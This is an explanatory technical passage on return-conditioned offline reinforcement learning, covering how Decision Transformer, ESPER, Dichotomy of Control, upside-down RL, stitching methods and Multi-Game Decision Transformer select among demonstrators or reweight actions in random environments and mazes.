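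The third example has no such remedy. The table sets ε to 10%.

| Action | Share of the data | Chance of paying 1 | Successes per 100 episodes | Share after asking for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 90% | 9 | 50% |
| Bad | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |

The bad action is nine times as common and succeeds a ninth as often, so the two actions produce equal numbers of successes. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore chooses between them evenly and earns 0.5 on average, while always choosing the good action would earn 0.9. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, does worse, because the model then chooses the bad action almost 99% of the time.

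The two rows could equally describe a rare expert and a common novice. The expert is nine times as likely to succeed, but the novice is nine times as common in the archive. A good demonstrator can therefore be clearly better than the rest and still get only half the weight after conditioning on success.

Filtered cloning has the same weakness. If we keep only the successful episodes in the table, nine come from each action. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove nearly the same bound for cloning the top episodes, with α now measuring how well the episodes above the cutoff cover the starting states.

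### ESPER: grouping episodes so that luck averages out

Paster and colleagues propose a method called ESPER, which sorts the episodes into groups and labels each episode with its group's average return instead of its own. The policy learns to predict actions given that average, and at test time the user asks for a high average.

The difficulty is in choosing the groups. If the machine's wins formed one group and its losses another, the winning group would have an average of 1 and nothing would have changed. ESPER therefore requires group membership to carry no information about chance events. For a state s, an action a and a next state s′:

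P(s′ | s, a, group) = P(s′ | s, a)

A group containing only the machine's wins breaks this rule, because the machine pays every time within that group. The wins and losses have to stay in one group, where the average return is −2.5. The safe payments can form their own group, since that grouping depends only on the agent's choice. A request for a return of 1 now leads to the safe action.

ESPER enforces the rule with an adversarial loss, which trains two networks against each other. One assigns episodes to groups. The other predicts the next state from the group, state and action, and the first learns to assign groups that don't improve this prediction beyond what the state and action alone allow. Putting every episode in one group would also satisfy the rule, so the groups must still distinguish different ways of acting.

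In the gambling task, ESPER could achieve any return that was possible on average, while the return-conditioned agent could not reliably achieve a return of 1. The second test was Connect Four against an opponent that usually plays optimally but occasionally neglects the rightmost column. An agent can win by stacking its discs there, but only when the opponent fails to block. The return-conditioned agent sometimes relied on this mistake. ESPER found groups that corresponded to winning and losing behavior.

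The third test used 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles while new ones appear at random. Paster and colleagues changed the rules so that the agent wins by making a 128 tile. The groups corresponded to random and expert play, and ESPER could solve the task, whereas the return-conditioned agent could not separate skillful wins from lucky ones. In all three tests, ESPER's achieved return matched the requested return much more closely, and the match improved with more data.

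ESPER's best performance was higher than that of value-based methods such as conservative Q-learning (CQL). This advantage must come from the two games, because no action in the gambling task has a higher average return than the safe payment, and a method that correctly estimates each action's average return will also choose it.

Paster and colleagues liken the groups to data from distinct policies. On this view, ESPER recovers the demonstrators from an unlabeled archive, estimates each one's average return, and uses the target return to select among them. The 2048 result fits this view best because its groups matched two recognizable levels of play.

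The comparison is limited because ESPER recovers patterns of behavior with repeatable results, which may or may not match the people or programs that supplied the data. In the gambling task, a single random agent produced all the data, yet the groups separate its choices as if several players had made them. In an environment without chance, every episode could be its own group, because no grouping would reveal anything about luck, and ESPER would reduce to ordinary return conditioning.

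### Dichotomy of Control: choosing a behavior by its average return

Yang and colleagues raise two objections to ESPER. First, its rule covers random changes of state but not random rewards, so it could miss the randomness of a machine whose payout appears only in the reward. Second, the policy still receives a return, so the same request covers two very different groups if their average returns are equal. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, with equal success, requesting their average return doesn't specify which one the model should copy.

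Their own method drops the return as an input. During training, an encoder network reads the whole episode and summarizes it in a code z, and the policy learns to predict each action from the history and z. The code may contain information about the agent's future behavior. It must contain none about future luck, which they express with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

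MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

The code must not improve predictions of the reward or the next state beyond what the history and current action already allow. In practice, a second network checks for any such improvement, and the training loss penalizes the encoder for what it detects.

Even encoding future actions can leak the outcome of a bet. A player who has just won may raise the next bet, so a code that records the raise would also reveal the win.

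Earlier methods limited the total amount of information in z, without distinguishing the agent's choices from chance. Yang and colleagues call the resulting trade-off "lose-lose", because a limit tight enough to remove the luck also removes the differences in behavior, while a looser one lets the luck back in.

At test time, the agent samples many codes that are plausible for the starting state. Another network estimates the average return of each, and the policy acts on the code with the highest estimate. In the choice between a sure 10 and a 1% chance of 100, the estimated return is 1 for the gambling code and 10 for the cautious code, so the agent takes the sure 10.

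A demonstrator's identity would be an ideal code because it helps predict the actions but, once an action is known, gives no further information about how the environment will respond. A return does give such information, since knowing that an episode ended on 100 reveals that the gamble paid off. The method thus comes close to explicit demonstrator selection, except that a learned code replaces k and is chosen for its estimated average return. As with ESPER, though, the codes need not match the archive's actual sources.

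Yang and colleagues prove that their policies are consistent, meaning that the average return matches the one predicted by the code. In their experiments on highly random environments, their method outperformed both return conditioning and the methods with the blunter restriction.

### When repeated training makes the agent worse

Decision Transformer conditions once, on a fixed archive, but upside-down reinforcement learning can repeat the process. The agent acts on a command, such as "reach state 1 in one step", and the training program then relabels the episode with the state the agent actually reached. A new policy learns to predict the actions from these labels and collects the next batch of episodes. One might hope that each policy would improve on the previous one.

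Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, proved that it need not. With unlimited data, each round produces the policy

πₙ₊₁(a | s, goal) ∝ π̄ₙ(a | s) · P(goal | s, a)

where π̄ₙ is the previous policy averaged over all the commands the agent was following. The second factor favors actions that often reach the goal, as in ordinary action reweighting. The averaging does the damage, because it discards what the agent was trying to do.

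The example has two possible end states and two actions. Each action leads to its matching state 60% of the time and to the other state 40%. The best policy always takes the action that matches the command, so it reaches the requested state 60% of the time. Suppose training begins with this policy and collects 100 episodes, half with each command. Of the 50 episodes with the command to reach state 1, on average 30 end there and 20 end in state 0. The other 50 have the same split with the states swapped.

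Fifty episodes are now labeled with state 1. In 30 of them the agent took the right action, and in the other 20 it was aiming for state 0 and missed. The new policy therefore takes the right action only 60% of the time. It reaches the requested state with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, barely better than chance. Further rounds don't change these probabilities, and starting from a random policy leads to the same ones.

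The two commands effectively turned one agent into two reliable demonstrators, and the relabeling mixed up their episodes. Cloning the actions with the original commands as labels would have preserved the best policy. The problem is widespread. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the process can't converge to the best policy if two goals need different actions in the same state and every action has some chance of reaching either goal on the final step.

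These methods have nevertheless worked well on many benchmarks. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, where they show that behavior is close to optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. Their analysis also covers goal-conditioned supervised learning and Online Decision Transformer, which continues to train on its own new episodes. Away from the deterministic case, however, a tiny change in an environment's probabilities can cause a sudden jump in how often the agent reaches its goals. The results apply to environments with finitely many states and actions, and they don't account for the errors of real networks.

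### Conditioning on success without rewarding luck

Luck does not harm every form of conditioning. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that when each episode either succeeds or fails and only success matters, imitating the successful episodes exactly never makes a policy worse, even in a random environment. The relative improvement at a state is at least what he calls action-influence, which is the variance of the success rate across the demonstrator's actions divided by the square of the mean success rate.

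In the example with the good and bad actions, plain cloning succeeds 18% of the time and conditioning on success raises this to 50%, a gain of 178%. The action-influence is also 1.78, because it equals the relative gain in a one-step task. The conditioned policy is a real improvement but still far from the best one. With fresh data from the new policy, a second round of conditioning would raise the share of good actions to 90%, and a third to almost 99%. The relabeling error in the two-state example can't occur here because there is only one goal.

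When the actions have similar success rates, conditioning barely helps. Russo gives an example with two equally common actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better action.

On this account, a high target return does harm because it defines success poorly. If the target is 100 points, a sure 10 counts as a failure. Russo describes a labeling rule that avoids this. The rule scales every return to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each episode as a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. An episode worth 100 always counts as a success, one worth 10 counts a tenth of the time, and one worth nothing never counts.

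When choosing between the two actions, the cautious player now succeeds in 10% of episodes and the gambler in 1%. If both supplied equal amounts of data, conditioning on success selects the cautious player 91% of the time and earns about 9.2 points on average, compared with 5.5 for plain cloning. Conditioning multiplies each demonstrator's weight by its average return, so a rare jackpot counts only as much as it contributes to that average.

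The labeling rule is safe, but its effect can be small. Russo simulates 100 slot machines, of which 99 pay 0.5 on average but very erratically, and one reliably pays about 0.9. Choosing at random earns 0.504 on average. The labeling rule raises the good machine's weight only from 1% to 1.8%, and average earnings to 0.507. Counting only returns above a moderately high threshold works much better, because the good machine nearly always exceeds it while the others often fall short. If the threshold is too high, the erratic machines exceed it more often than the good one, and the policy becomes worse than the original. A user who sets a target return faces the same trade-off, usually without knowing how high a target has to be before it does harm.

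Russo also notes that when the data comes from a mixture of policies, the guarantee may hold only if the state includes the whole history. His theorems describe exact conditioning, apart from one bound on the effect of training error. He leaves open how well the predicted gains hold up in large-scale training.

A recent method designed for stitching, a different problem, could make this one worse. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) condition the model at every state on the highest return-to-go that the data contains from there. This makes good sense in deterministic environments, where their analysis begins. Applied literally to the choice between 10 and 100 points, the same rule would condition on 100 and select the gambler.

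Yang and Zhang's penalty on actions with a lower estimated value discourages the gamble, because a value is the average return over everything that might happen next. A well-trained estimate would rate the gamble at 1 point and the safe action at 10, so a higher target should not push the model toward the gamble. However, the penalty requires learning values, which return conditioning was meant to avoid.

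## Mazes: when no demonstrator did the whole task

An archive can contain every step of a route even though no recorded episode follows it from start to finish. Suppose a maze has a start A, a junction B and an exit C that gives a reward of 1. Demonstrators called explorers start at A. Half the time they walk through B into a dead end, D, and half the time they turn off into another dead end, E. Others, called finishers, start at B and always walk to C. The maze is deterministic. To get from A to C, an agent has to join part of an explorer's trajectory to a finisher's, which researchers call stitching.

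Dynamic programming finds the route by working backward from the exit:

1. At B, the move toward C leads to a reward of 1 and the move toward D leads to nothing. The value of B is the better of the two, which is 1.
2. At A, the move toward B pays nothing itself but leads to a state worth 1. The move toward E leads to nothing.
3. The agent therefore goes from A to B and from B to C.

Each calculation uses one recorded move and the value of the state it leads to, so it doesn't matter that different demonstrators made the moves.

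A return-conditioned model learns from the return of the whole episode. For a request of 1 at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(toward B | A, return of 1) = (1/2 × 0) / 0

No episode from A earned 1, so the formula gives no answer. More data from the same demonstrators would leave both numbers at zero. Demonstrator selection fails because no demonstrator who starts at A reaches the exit, and action reweighting fails because neither of the explorers' first moves was ever followed by a success.

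Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyze a maze much like this one and prove that no choice of targets gets the agent out more than half the time. To reach half, the user must ask for a return of 0 at A, which sends the agent to B half the time, and then for a return of 1 at B. Under the usual rule, which changes the target only by subtracting the rewards received, the target stays at 0 and the agent never gets out.

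Memory makes the problem worse. If the model's input shows only the junction, the demonstrator could be an explorer or a finisher, so a target of 1 can still select the finisher. If the input also shows that the agent came from A, the demonstrator must be an explorer, and explorers always turn toward D. The model then gives the finisher a probability of zero, which no target can raise.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated point that moves around a plane with walls. In the easier dataset, some episodes began at the start and moved upward, and others began on the left and moved to the goal. The small RvS network, which receives only the current state, did almost as well as dynamic programming. Decision Transformer failed with all six target returns the experimenters tried. From the start, it always reproduced the upward trajectories and went past the turn toward the goal.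 This is good behavioral evidence that the history can determine which demonstrator the model copies, even when the requested return is one that demonstrator never achieved.

The *RvS* network succeeded because the average recorded behavior at the start happened to lead to a region where the requested return made sense. The network had never seen that return at the start, so it fell back on the average behavior instead of following the request. The harder dataset added episodes that moved right from the same start. The average behavior then led mostly to the right, and the *RvS* network failed too.

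### Asking for more than anyone achieved

When a target exceeds every return in the data, the model's behavior depends on how the network extrapolates, because training doesn't determine what it should do. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) studies a task with two steps, where the reward at each step is 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. One demonstrator takes the right action only at the first step and another only at the second, so both get a return of 1. The user asks the model for a return of 2.

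The archive contains the right action at both steps. But each first action appears with the same return, so nothing in the data favors the right one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no Decision Transformer reliably earns 2, assuming that a model given an unfamiliar request mixes the behaviors recorded in the same state. If the model starts with the right action, its target falls to 1. A model without a memory will then act correctly again, because the only demonstrator with 1 still to earn at that point took the right action next. A model with a memory receives conflicting inputs, because the remaining target matches one demonstrator and the first action matches the other.

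Models without a memory have a different weakness. Zhou and colleagues construct two worlds that need different first moves but produce identical training examples. In the simplest version, each episode has two steps and the agent can go left or right:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Going left pays | on step 2 only | always |
| Going right pays | on step 1 only | never |
| Demonstrators | always left, or always right | left then right, or right then left |
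| Best first move | right | left |

In both worlds, both first moves appear with a return-to-go of 1. On the second step, left appears with 1 and right with 0. A model that learns only from single steps labeled with the return-to-go gets the same training data in both worlds, so in one of them it must fall at least half a point short. Dynamic programming can distinguish the two worlds because it uses the individual rewards.

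Zhou and colleagues also built a maze in which half the recorded episodes took a long detour to the goal and the other half took the first part of the shortcut and stopped. The average return of these episodes was 40.7 and the best was 71.8. Decision Transformer averaged 57.2 and cloning the top 10% averaged 54.0, so neither matched the best episode.

Conservative Q-learning did worse still, at 34.8. Zhou and colleagues trace the particular difficulty of learning values with a neural network to a condition called Bellman completeness. The network must be able to represent the result of every update as well as the final values, and a larger network doesn't always satisfy this. If some demonstrator has done the whole task, copying it can be much easier than learning values. When the archive included episodes that took the whole shortcut, a simple return-conditioned network averaged between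 90 and 113, depending on its size, and conservative Q-learning never exceeded 38.

### When a good return is possible but almost never recorded

Return coverage, the frequency of the requested return in the data, can also be too low even when it is above zero. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show how severe this problem can be, using an example with one demonstrator in a deterministic environment with four states.

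At the start, the demonstrator chooses evenly between two routes. On the better route, one action pays 1 per step, but the demonstrator takes it only 10% of the time. On the worse route, one action pays 0.5 per step, and the demonstrator takes it half the time. Any other action ends the earnings. To earn k points on the better route, the demonstrator must take the 10% action k times in a row. On the worse route, it must take the 50% action 2k times. The probabilities of choosing each route and then earning k are therefore

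better route: 0.5 × 0.1ᵏ
worse route: 0.5 × 0.5²ᵏ = 0.5 × 0.25ᵏ

A request for 1 point makes the worse route 2.5 times as likely as the better one. A request for 5 points raises that ratio to almost 100, because the demonstrator is so clumsy on the better route that moderate returns there are very rare. Only a request above H/2, where H is the number of steps, rules out the worse route, which can't return more than that. Returns that high occur in at most one episode in 2 × 10^(H/2), or one in 20 billion with 20 steps.

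Dynamic programming requires only one example of each useful move. The 10% action appears in about one episode in 20, and its reward and next state are enough to determine that repeating it is best. Filtered cloning has the same problem as return conditioning, because it would have to keep an exponentially small share of the episodes.

Coverage also limits how much a small training error can cost. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that

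J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ (C/α) · H² · √(2L)

J(π) is the average return of the exact conditional policy, and J(π̂) is that of the trained network. L is the network's average prediction error, and C measures how much more often the exact policy visits some states than the demonstrators did. The return coverage α is now the smallest probability, over all states, of the return requested there. Dividing by α accounts for rare returns, which contribute almost nothing to the average error, so a network can predict well overall and still be badly wrong about the one return the user requests.

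They found the same effect in a simulation where a point moved randomly, with a drift toward one corner. The reward was 1 per step in the goal region and −1 per step in a larger ring around it, so episodes that reached the goal usually had a negative return. Return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive return. Without the ring, and with a reward that rose smoothly toward the goal, the models performed well, though not as well as the best dynamic programming method.

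### Using the state reached as the goal

A failed attempt at one goal often succeeds at another, so goal conditioning might seem to avoid the problem. An explorer who ends up at D has demonstrated how to reach D, whatever the explorer intended. Hindsight relabeling treats the state an episode reached as if it had been the goal. In goal-conditioned supervised learning, the training program picks a recorded state and action, takes a later state from the same episode as the goal, and trains the model to predict the action from the earlier state and the goal.

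Goal conditioning works well when every goal has its own demonstrator. In *The Quality-Diversity Transformer*, Macé, Pierrot and colleagues (2023) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce policies for a simulated four-legged robot that each ended their walk in a different place. They kept the policies that most consistently ended in the same place across runs, then trained one transformer on their episodes with the final position as the goal. The transformer reached requested positions more accurately than the original policies did, and generalized to some extent to positions it had not seen. Here, conditioning on a destination is close to selecting a demonstrator, because the destination nearly identifies the policy.

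When an agent collects its own data while trying to reach many goals, averaging its behavior over those goals can make its policy worse. In the two-state example of Štrupl and colleagues, this averaging made an already optimal policy suboptimal. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that the next step, reweighting, never makes the averaged policy worse. Reweighting multiplies each action's probability by the discounted probability of reaching the requested goal later, which has the same form as the value function that dynamic programming estimates. But the averaged policy can be much worse than the one the agent already had for that goal.

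In their example, with one state and two goals, the new policies earn about 13% less than the old ones. They prove that further rounds can make a policy steadily worse and that neither more data nor a larger network prevents this.

Averaging is harmless if the goals take the agent through separate parts of the maze, and it can reduce errors if they require similar actions. It hurts performance where goals share states but require different actions, such as at a junction. Eysenbach and colleagues propose a modified method that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

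### Why more data does not connect A to C

Relabeling alone can't solve the maze. The explorers supply examples with the goals B, D and E, and the finishers supply examples from B to C, but no example pairs a position at A with the goal C. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines stitching as success on such pairs, where the start and the goal both appear in the data but never in the same trajectory, and calls this combinatorial generalization.

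They note that a memoryless clone, which averages the archive's policies at each state, visits every state as often as the demonstrators did overall but can link states that none of them linked. If explorers and finishers supply equally many episodes, two-thirds of the recorded moves at B go toward C. Starting at A, the clone reaches B half the time and then C two-thirds of the time, so it gets out in a third of its attempts. It stitches accidentally when it switches demonstrators at the junction. A return-conditioned model that starts with a target of 0 never gets out.

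The training examples for goal conditioning come from the separate demonstrators, so they don't include the new pairs that the averaged policy would produce. Ghugare and colleagues give a five-state example in which the averaged policy sometimes goes from state 2 to state 4, but data from the two demonstrators never pairs those states, however much is collected. Training a larger network on the same examples gives no more reason to expect it to get the missing pair right. A network may still generalize to the pair, but the training data doesn't guarantee that it will.

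It also explains why Decision Transformer could find new routes on Chen and colleagues' 20-node graph. All the data came from a single random walker with no memory. The averaged policy was the walker's own, so any route the model put together was one the walker could have taken in a single episode.

Ghugare and colleagues had to build new datasets to test the argument, because many of the supposedly unseen pairs of start and goal in the standard D4RL mazes, which are meant to require stitching, were already in the data. On the new datasets, both Decision Transformer and the *RvS* network failed to stitch, even with abundant data.

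Their remedy changes the training examples. The program takes an explorer's move from A with the goal B and finds a state near B in another trajectory, here a finisher's. It then replaces the goal with a later state from that finisher's episode, such as C. The model now has an example of how to start from A when the goal is C. Across ten environments, some with camera images as input, this improved the methods' generalization by a factor of up to 2.5.

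The resulting policy is new, because no demonstrator in the archive goes from A to C, but it consists of an explorer's move followed by a finisher's. The method needs a reliable measure of which states are close together, since two positions on opposite sides of a wall may look close but have no path between them. Each replacement joins only two trajectories, so a route made from three would need another step.

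### Learned values as targets

Another remedy is to correct the returns before training. The Q-learning Decision Transformer of Taku Yamagata and colleagues learns values by conservative Q-learning, then uses them to relabel the return-to-go in the archive. In the maze, the explorer's move from A to B originally has a return-to-go of 0, because the episode ended at D. The learned value of B is 1, so the move is relabeled 1, and requesting a return of 1 at A now selects it. The method does more than select among demonstrators, because dynamic programming finds the new route and the transformer learns to follow it.

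The Elastic Decision Transformer of Yueh-Hua Wu and colleagues is closer to selection among demonstrators. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model shortens its history during an episode to discard unhelpful past experience. An agent at B could drop the evidence that it has been copying an explorer and then copy a finisher.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) replace the return with a learned code in *ContextFormer*. One network summarizes each trajectory as a list of numbers, and a transformer learns to predict actions given that summary. Training also moves a separate code toward the summaries of a few expert trajectories and away from those of weaker ones, and the agent uses this code throughout every test episode. They argue that the code also draws on fragments of weak trajectories that resemble expert behavior. On D4RL mazes, they used the ten highest-return episodes as the experts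 and compared the method with published scores.

| Maze | Decision Transformer | Q-learning Decision Transformer | ContextFormer | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 196.4 | 190.1 | 204.2 | 216.7 |
| U-shaped | 31.0 | 57.3 | 61.8 | 94.7 |
| Medium | 8.2 | 13.3 | 63.6 | 41.8 |
| Large | 2.3 | 31.0 | 33.8 | 49.6 |

Relabeling with learned values helped in the three harder mazes, but in every maze the transformer scored lower than the Q-learning method that supplied the values. Training a second model to imitate actions labeled with these values evidently loses some of the information in them. ContextFormer beat Q-learning only in the medium maze, where its scores varied widely between runs.

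ContextFormer is the repair most like demonstrator selection, because conditioning on its code amounts to asking for expert behavior. But in the example maze, the best episodes all start at B, so the transformer is never trained with their code at A and must extrapolate, as it would with an unfamiliar return. Much of ContextFormer's advantage also comes from the expert data itself. When Zhang and colleagues gave Decision Transformer the same five expert trajectories on six robot datasets that depend less on stitching, its total score was only 4% lower than ContextFormer's.

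### Simulating the missing episodes

Zhou and colleagues deliberately use the stitching that the clone did by accident. They train one network to predict the next state and reward, and another to clone the average behavior in each state, using only the current state as input. The two networks generate simulated episodes, some of which switch demonstrators at a junction. They keep only the episodes with a higher predicted return than any in the archive and train a return-conditioned policy on those.

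In the maze with the shortcut, this raised the average return to 91.5, above the archive's best of 71.8. They also tested it on three simulated robot-arm tasks. Some recorded episodes completed only the first phase, such as opening a drawer, and others started with that phase already done.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Plain cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Simulated episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
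| Pick and place | 0% | 7% | 22% | 48% |
| Closed drawer | 0% | 38% | 11% | 51% |
| Blocked drawer | 0% | 61% | 34% | 68% |

Plain cloning beat Decision Transformer on every task even though it used no rewards. The cloned policy saw only the current state, so once the drawer was open it could switch to imitating the demonstrators who grasp the object. The two models also had different architectures, which could explain some of the gap, but the result fits the pattern of the earlier maze experiments.

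The final policy is new, and its training data includes complete routes that no demonstrator took. The method still selects, but among simulated episodes. It depends heavily on the quality of the simulation. When Zhou and colleagues replaced either network with a simpler one, success at picking and placing fell to zero. The method doesn't remove the exponential problem either. In the four-state example, the cloned policy would earn a high return as rarely as the demonstrator did, so the program might have to simulate billions of episodes to find one. In a random environment, keeping the highest returns would also favor lucky episodes, and Zhou and colleagues leave that case open.

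### Choosing the best target at every state

Liu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, their rule of requesting the highest return-to-go recorded from each state does at least as well as any fixed initial target that the data supports. The agent selects a demonstrator again at every step, so it can copy one up to a junction and a better one afterwards.

In the example maze, however, this rule gets the agent out only half the time. The best return recorded from A is 0 whichever way the explorer turned, so the rule doesn't favor going to B. The target rises to 1 only if the agent happens to reach B. The rule works when ordinary behavior leads to the junction, as in a maze that Liu and colleagues tested, where every recorded episode from the start headed toward the successful path.

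Even there, return coverage mattered. Their program estimated the best return with quantile regression, which predicts a return that a chosen share of episodes don't exceed. When 10% of the archive's episodes reached the goal, the agent could stitch with a 95% quantile but not with an 85% quantile. When only 1% did, the 90% quantile was too low and the agent needed the 99% quantile.

The rule was far from sufficient in larger mazes. On D4RL's medium-sized mazes for a four-legged robot, Decision Transformer scored 0 and the version with the best recorded targets scored at most 3.4. Adding learned Q-values to training raised the score to about 50 on the one medium dataset where Liu and colleagues tested the combination.

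They also prove that repeated relabeling can close the gap in deterministic environments. Each pass works backward through every episode and replaces the return-to-go at step t with

max(rₜ + best(sₜ₊₁), rₜ + R̂ₜ₊₁)

Here best(sₜ₊₁) is the highest label that any episode had at the next state after the previous pass, and R̂ₜ₊₁ is this episode's own new label there. After one pass, the explorer's move from A to B has the label 1, because a finisher earned 1 from B. After H − 1 passes, the labels lead to the best policy that can be assembled from the recorded actions. Every update adds a reward to the best value of the next state, which is the calculation that solved the maze at the beginning. Liu and colleagues nevertheless distinguish this from dynamic programming because each pass uses only labels that already exist. The resulting policy copies recorded moves, but it chooses among them using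 labels that no longer match what any one demonstrator achieved.

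## Multi-Game Decision Transformer: learning from 4,100 stages of training

In the mazes, no demonstrator could do the whole task. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) instead trained a single network on an archive in which every demonstrator played whole games, at skill levels from beginner to expert.

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN, an early deep Q-learning agent, five times on each of 60 Atari games and saved everything it did. Lee and colleagues used two of the training runs for each of 41 games, without filtering the data. Each run has 50 stages of a million steps, which makes 4,100 stages and 4.1 billion steps in total. The input includes no label for the game or the stage. The screen reveals the game, which narrows the possible demonstrators to 100 (50 stages from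 each of two runs), but a beginner and an expert often face the same screen.

A stage contains many policies, because DQN updated its network every four steps, or about 250,000 times per stage. Each policy was almost deterministic, though. After a short initial period, DQN took the action with the highest estimated value on about 99% of steps and a random action on the rest.

Conditioning on return can't reweight a deterministic demonstrator's actions, because it always takes the same action in a given situation. If we count every setting of DQN's weights as a demonstrator, almost any benefit of conditioning on a high return must therefore come from selection, whereas if we count whole stages, some of that benefit counts as reweighting within a stage. A better question for this archive is whether the model keeps to one stage's way of playing.

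### How the model chooses its own target

Chen and colleagues set a target return by hand for each game, which is impractical for 41 games at once. Lee and colleagues put the return after the observation at each step of the sequence, so the model learns to predict the return as well as the action. They also clip every reward to between −1 and 1, so a return is roughly a count of scoring events, regardless of their point values. The model represents returns as whole numbers from −20 to 100.

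At every step of a game, the program does the following:

1. The model predicts a probability for each possible return-to-go R. This is a forecast of what the archive's players would earn from here.
2. The program multiplies each probability by exp(κ(R + 20)/120), with κ = 10, and rescales the results to add up to one.
3. It samples a target return from this tilted distribution.
4. The model predicts an action given that target, and the program samples one.

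Lee and colleagues call the procedure expert action inference. The exponential represents the probability that play is expert-level given its return, and they assume its shape instead of learning it. They also write it as exp(κR), but this omits the division by 120, without which one extra point would multiply a return's odds by about 22,000. With the division, it takes 12 extra points to multiply the odds by e, or about 2.7.

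Suppose the model forecasts four possible returns:

| Return | Forecast | Multiplier, relative to a return of 10 | Chance of becoming the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30% | 12.2 | 19.0% |
| 70 | 9.99% | 148 | 77.0% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1,808 | 0.9% |

The average target is about 63, compared with an average forecast of 25. The program rarely selects 100, because even a large multiplier leaves a return unlikely if the model gives it a near-zero probability. The program also drops the least likely returns before sampling, which would probably rule out 100 altogether. Lee and colleagues found that a simpler rule, drawing 128 returns from the forecast and using the highest, worked similarly well.

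If a beginner always earned 10, an intermediate player 40 and an expert 70, the table would show demonstrator selection, with the expert's weight rising from 10% to 77%. It would show action reweighting instead if one erratic player produced all four returns.

In general, the tilt multiplies a demonstrator's weight by the average of exp(R/12) over the returns it might get, which favors erratic players. A player who always earns 40 gets a factor of 28, while one who earns 10 or 60 with equal probability gets 75, despite a lower average return of 35. Russo's labeling rule avoids this bias because it uses the average return.

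Decision Transformer fixes a target at the start and subtracts the rewards as they arrive. Multi-Game Decision Transformer draws a new target at every step, so the target might be 70 on one step and 40 on the next. The model could then imitate an expert for one move and an intermediate player for the next.

### What the scores imply about selection

The largest model, with 200 million parameters, averaged 126% over the middle half of the games, on a scale where 100% is a human player's score. The archive averaged 101%. Because the archive's average includes the beginners, a model could exceed it by copying only the later stages, without beating its best demonstrators.

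The tilt alone was not enough either, because the network also has to model the archive well. A version with 40 million parameters used the same tilt and averaged 95% over five training runs, slightly below the archive. Lee and colleagues trained the largest model only once, so its score has no error estimate from repeated runs.

The comparison with plain cloning is more informative. The cloned model was the same transformer without the return tokens, and it received the same recent observations, actions and rewards. By Lee and colleagues' count, return conditioning did better in 31 of 41 games. It scored 14,706 in Asterix against 5,163 for cloning, and 5,174 in Seaquest against 1,176. The two were nearly equal in Freeway, and cloning scored higher in Carnival, 2,987 to 2,214. The returns clearly changed how the model played, but both selection and reweighting within stages would predict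 that.

Lee and colleagues also trained 40-million-parameter models on only the top 10% of each game's episodes. This filtering improved the cloned model but hurt the return-conditioned one, which performed best overall when trained on the full archive. On the robot tasks, by contrast, filtered cloning and Decision Transformer were about equal. A shortage of data probably hurt filtered cloning in Chen and colleagues' Atari tests, but it is a weaker explanation here because the top 10% probably still held hundreds of millions of steps across the games.

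The model also learns from weak play which actions precede low returns. Without those examples, it has less contrast to learn what a high return implies. The result fits a model that learns from every demonstrator and selects among them only at test time, much as the persona account describes language models. But a model that learned only to reweight actions would also benefit from the contrast.

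In a number of games, the model exceeded the best score in its training data. Lee and colleagues used the model's three best episodes for this comparison, to match its best play against the best in the data. The test was easier than the recorded games. Agarwal and colleagues had recorded DQN playing with sticky actions, which replaced its chosen move with the previous one a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues tested without sticky actions, so even an exact copy of the best demonstrator might have outscored the demonstrator's recorded games. The cloned model was also tested without them, so the comparison with cloning is unaffected.

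Agarwal and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on the full archive of DQN's recordings, one game at a time, and left sticky actions on, so the test was no easier than DQN's. Their best method outscored the fully trained DQN in 49 of 60 games. The archive therefore contains enough information to surpass its best demonstrator, at least for a method that learns values.

### Four frames of evidence

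Lee and colleagues gave the model only four frames of context, containing three completed actions, which is little evidence for identifying a player. Suppose an expert makes the best move 60% of the time and an intermediate player 50%. Three best moves in a row raise the probability that the player is the expert from 50% to only 63%. If the expert would earn 30 points more, the tilt multiplies the expert's odds by 12.2, far more than the history does.

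In Decision Transformer with a window of 20 or 50 steps, a long history can outweigh the request. In the multi-game model, by contrast, the request can select a demonstrator again at every step, but nothing from earlier in the game holds the model to that choice. A habit that shows only over hundreds of frames, such as clearing one side of the screen first, would persist only if the current screen or the target kept indicating the same player. The model therefore selects something closer to a level of skill than a particular player.

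We also can't use the archive for the most direct test of whether traits carry over to other tasks, because each DQN agent in it played only one game. The Breakout and Seaquest experts had the same algorithm and amount of practice, but they are separate networks. The model's skill did transfer to new games. After training on the 41 games, it learned five others from 1% of their recordings better than the alternatives did, though this could come from a general understanding of screens and controls.

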